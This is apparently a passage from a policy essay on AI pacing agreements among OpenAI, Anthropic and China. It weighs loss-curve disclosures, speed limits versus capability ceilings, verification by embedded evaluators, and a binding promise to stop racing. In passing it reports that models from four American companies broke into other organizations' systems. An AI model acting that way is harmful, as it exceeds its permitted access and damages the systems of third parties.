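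An honest lab would ask for that correction and keep negotiating, while a biased one might treat the flaw as a reason to reject the idea. Zarkesh, in the letter he published four days after Pachocki's post, called the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He worried that Anthropic would find it hard to trust a competitor or support a rule that weakened its own position.

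In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic to publish its own figures and complained that it had said it preferred capability tests without naming one. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Kaplan (2026) described as a release "in kind". He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which he thought a complete pacing system would have to mitigate.

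Anthropic took twelve days to do what Zarkesh feared it would find difficult. That counts against the strongest form of his charge, but because Anthropic replied under public pressure, the reply is weaker evidence of its motives than an immediate one would have been. Its reservations were also reasonable. Pachocki himself had listed weaknesses, including that loss doesn't account for progress made after pretraining. Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a simple limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other proposals, partly because developers could game it. They have no frontier model to protect, so their agreement suggests that Anthropic's objections were not just excuses.

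### The rival essays

On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay on pacing, and Altman published one a few hours later. Amodei wanted legal speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman calling for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Landymore responds that Altman runs a company that could do something about this.

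A speed limit would slow every company and let the leader keep its lead, whereas a ceiling would make the leader wait at the limit while the others caught up. A leading lab that wants to stay ahead should therefore prefer a speed limit. That fits Anthropic's preference, but only loosely, because OpenAI's best public model had roughly tied with Anthropic's two weeks earlier. Amodei also had a safety reason for preferring a speed limit, since he thinks automated research could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

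In his essay, Amodei also announced the costliest step of the autumn, a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run. He said the company was acting proactively, not in response to a specific security incident. By 28 November, Anthropic's market value had fallen well below its first-day level, closer to $1 trillion, so it was a bad time to tell shareholders that the next model would be late.

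A cynical lab would probably have waited for a better moment. A biased lab would also have been reluctant, because the delay affected training and not just sales. But Lifland estimates that such a delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so Anthropic gave up little of its lead. The delay shows that Anthropic will take some competitive risk for safety. A delay of six months, or one that let OpenAI move clearly ahead, would be a much harder test of whether Anthropic still puts leading first.

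### How much trust is enough

Zarkesh thinks every pacing agreement will leave room for judgment, so the labs must trust each other to follow its spirit. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it would be foolish to give up a lead for a promise nobody can check. OpenAI calculated its loss figures itself, on a private set of its own code, and its executives had reportedly dismissed safety warnings that same year. Anthropic has also broken a pledge, so OpenAI has similar reason to be cautious.

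A lab can agree to slow down without trusting its rivals completely. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agree to a slowdown that would lower the risk by three points if OpenAI kept its word, but raise it by six if OpenAI cheated, because a less careful lab would take the lead. Anthropic should then slow down only if it thinks OpenAI is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word. If evaluators inside OpenAI could catch cheating early enough to limit the increase to one point, a 25% chance would be enough.

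The defenders are right about unverified promises, but that is a reason to arrange verification quickly rather than go on as before. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and Anthropic has started working with some. Zarkesh's charge would become much stronger if OpenAI gave evaluators similar access, the evaluators found that OpenAI was keeping its commitments, and Anthropic still refused to slow down.

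Anthropic could make its response easier to judge by saying beforehand what evidence from OpenAI would change its plans. Without such a standard, a suspicious lab can always find another reason to put off changing them. OpenAI could do the same for Anthropic, and some safety researchers would think it needed to. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

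### What China would have to do

Even if every American lab became careful, Amodei's argument would still include one rival, China. In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This could mean that China might build AI carelessly and lose control of it, or that it might keep control of its AI and use it to dominate other countries or its own people.

China could ease the fear of carelessness by testing its models against a shared standard before release, reporting dangerous incidents, and letting inspectors verify a limit on self-improving AI. These steps would not settle the fear of domination, because a government would need well-controlled AI to dominate people. Verified limits on how far either side's AI could advance, or on its use for surveillance and war, might ease that fear. If only a democratic China would end it, the need to lead will probably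 outlast any safety agreement, and Anthropic should say so.

Amodei's list of possible agreements suggests that he would not need rivals to become trustworthy in general. ABC News reports that he thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit on self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. Those treaties only required each side to accept limits that both could check.

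Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Chinese leaders could therefore see the plan as an attempt to keep them behind. They can also claim that they must lead for the sake of safety, since models from four American companies recently broke into other organizations' systems. Amodei has welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, a modest measure that both sides can use without giving up an advantage.

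Until there is an agreement, the size of the American lead limits how long American labs can slow down on their own. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos's hacking skills about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. A lead of that size leaves room for a six-week delay, but not for the extra year or two Amodei would like to spend on alignment, unless export controls widen the gap or China slows down too. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

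At most, the China premise shows that some developer in a democratic country should be ahead of China. OpenAI or Google could be that developer, with Anthropic in third place. To justify its own lead, Anthropic still has to show that it is more careful than they are, which gets harder as they become more careful.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI and assist it instead. None of the offers of autumn 2026 went that far. OpenAI no longer takes that position, and in November its leaders proposed limits under which all the labs would keep competing.

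OpenAI's old promise was a good idea, but it had a serious weakness because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was careful enough. A biased lab could make such a promise in good faith and never keep it, because it would never judge any rival careful enough. A binding version would need an outside judge, published criteria for what counts as careful and close to success, and a penalty that the rival or a court could enforce.

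With those terms, the promise would be a costly signal in Spence's sense. Suppose a lab has a 40% chance of winning the race. If it values a careful rival's success at 95% as much as its own, it loses 2% of the value of winning by keeping the promise. If it values the rival's success at 20% as much, it loses 32%. Signing would therefore be much harder for a lab that mainly wants to win than for one that mainly wants a safe outcome. A biased lab would probably accept the principle but resist the outside judge.

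A lab far behind gives up little by promising to stop, because it was unlikely to win anyway, and a lab far ahead doesn't expect to have to stop. OpenAI made its promise in 2018, when Google looked much stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic are now nearly level, so either would risk a great deal by signing, and a signature would be much better evidence than it was then.

A lab could refuse to sign in good faith. If two leading labs joined forces, they would need permission from competition authorities, and their combined power would alarm anyone who shares Altman's stated worry about concentrated control. Anthropic also now has public shareholders who might sue. Its safety policy offers a partial substitute, under which it would match competitors' precautions when all of them are containing the risk. But Anthropic could still try to overtake a careful leader, as long as it took the same precautions.

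A smaller promise would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could agree not to train a more capable model than the leading lab had whenever independent evaluators found that lab at least as careful as Anthropic. It could keep its staff, customers and safety research, and would give up only the attempt to be first.
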